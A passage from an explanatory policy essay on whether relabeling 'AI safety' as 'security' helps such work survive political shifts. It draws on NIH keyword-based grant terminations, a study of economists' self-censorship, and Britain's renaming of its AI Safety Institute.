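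NIH's FIRST program, which helped universities recruit faculty from a wider range of backgrounds, is another example. NIH ended all of the program's awards in spring 2025, regardless of what the faculty studied, according to *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*. Removing every flagged word from a project on heart disease would not have saved the award, because the objection was to the program.

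Officials can also update their lists of suspicious terms. A lawsuit filed in September 2026, quoted by Xie and colleagues, alleges that NIH built its newer screening tool from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated. If so, replacing a suspicious term with a popular alternative would work only until enough people did the same.

These figures do not show what percentage of grants survived because their summaries were changed. The comparison of edited summaries includes only awards that continued, so it leaves out any that were edited and then cancelled anyway. It also does not show how many of the edited awards NIH would have cancelled without the changes, or who made them. The 37.8-point gap is a difference between subjects that remains after accounting for some features of the wording, not an effect of the wording itself.

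Fear of a word list can affect work that officials do not control. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. It compared papers from US universities that depend more on federal research money with papers from those that depend less, before and after the lists became known in early 2025. The share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities.

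About half of that decline came from papers whose main research question was about one of those subjects, so economists were avoiding some topics as well as changing their vocabulary. Papers that did not acknowledge federal funding also showed the decline, which Rohner and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-censorship. The effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when they classified authors only by their own university, so its exact size should be treated with some caution.

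For AI policy, this suggests that a label matters most when officials have thousands of items to review and little time for each. A keyword search could put a small "AI safety" grant at risk even if nobody who read the grant would object to its subject. But senior officials considered the AI Safety Institute and the chip export rule individually, and they had time to learn what each measure did, with industry lobbyists willing to explain.

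Political opposition is also milder in the AI case. Trump's officials kept asking for tests of AI models and for research on AI control, so they mostly objected to the word "safety" rather than to the work. A new label therefore has a better chance of helping here than it had for research on sexual and gender minorities. The grants also suggest that relabeling has a drawback, because people who change how they describe their work often end up changing the work.

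### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

Britain offers a comparison with much less party conflict. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute had therefore already survived a change of governing party with "safety" in its name. This is evidence against the idea that risk framing makes such a body fragile in general, but it is a single case, and the two British parties did not disagree about the institute the way Republicans and Democrats disagreed about Biden's AI policy. By contrast, between 1989 and 2012 British ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly ones that attracted a lot of media attention.

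The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, weapons and crime. It set up a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, Lutnick made a similar change in the US, dropping discrimination and other wider harms from the US center's tasks.

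In 2026, after its renaming, the institute still had a far larger budget and staff than the American center, though it is unclear how much the renaming affected either. The government's continued funding of an organisation that size makes it unlikely that the new name was meant to hide a closure.

Research on loss of control also continued. In July 2025, five months after the change, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. Both governments now describe their testing as security, but the American center's published evaluations do not cover this subject. Governments can evidently include loss of control in security work if ministers want to.
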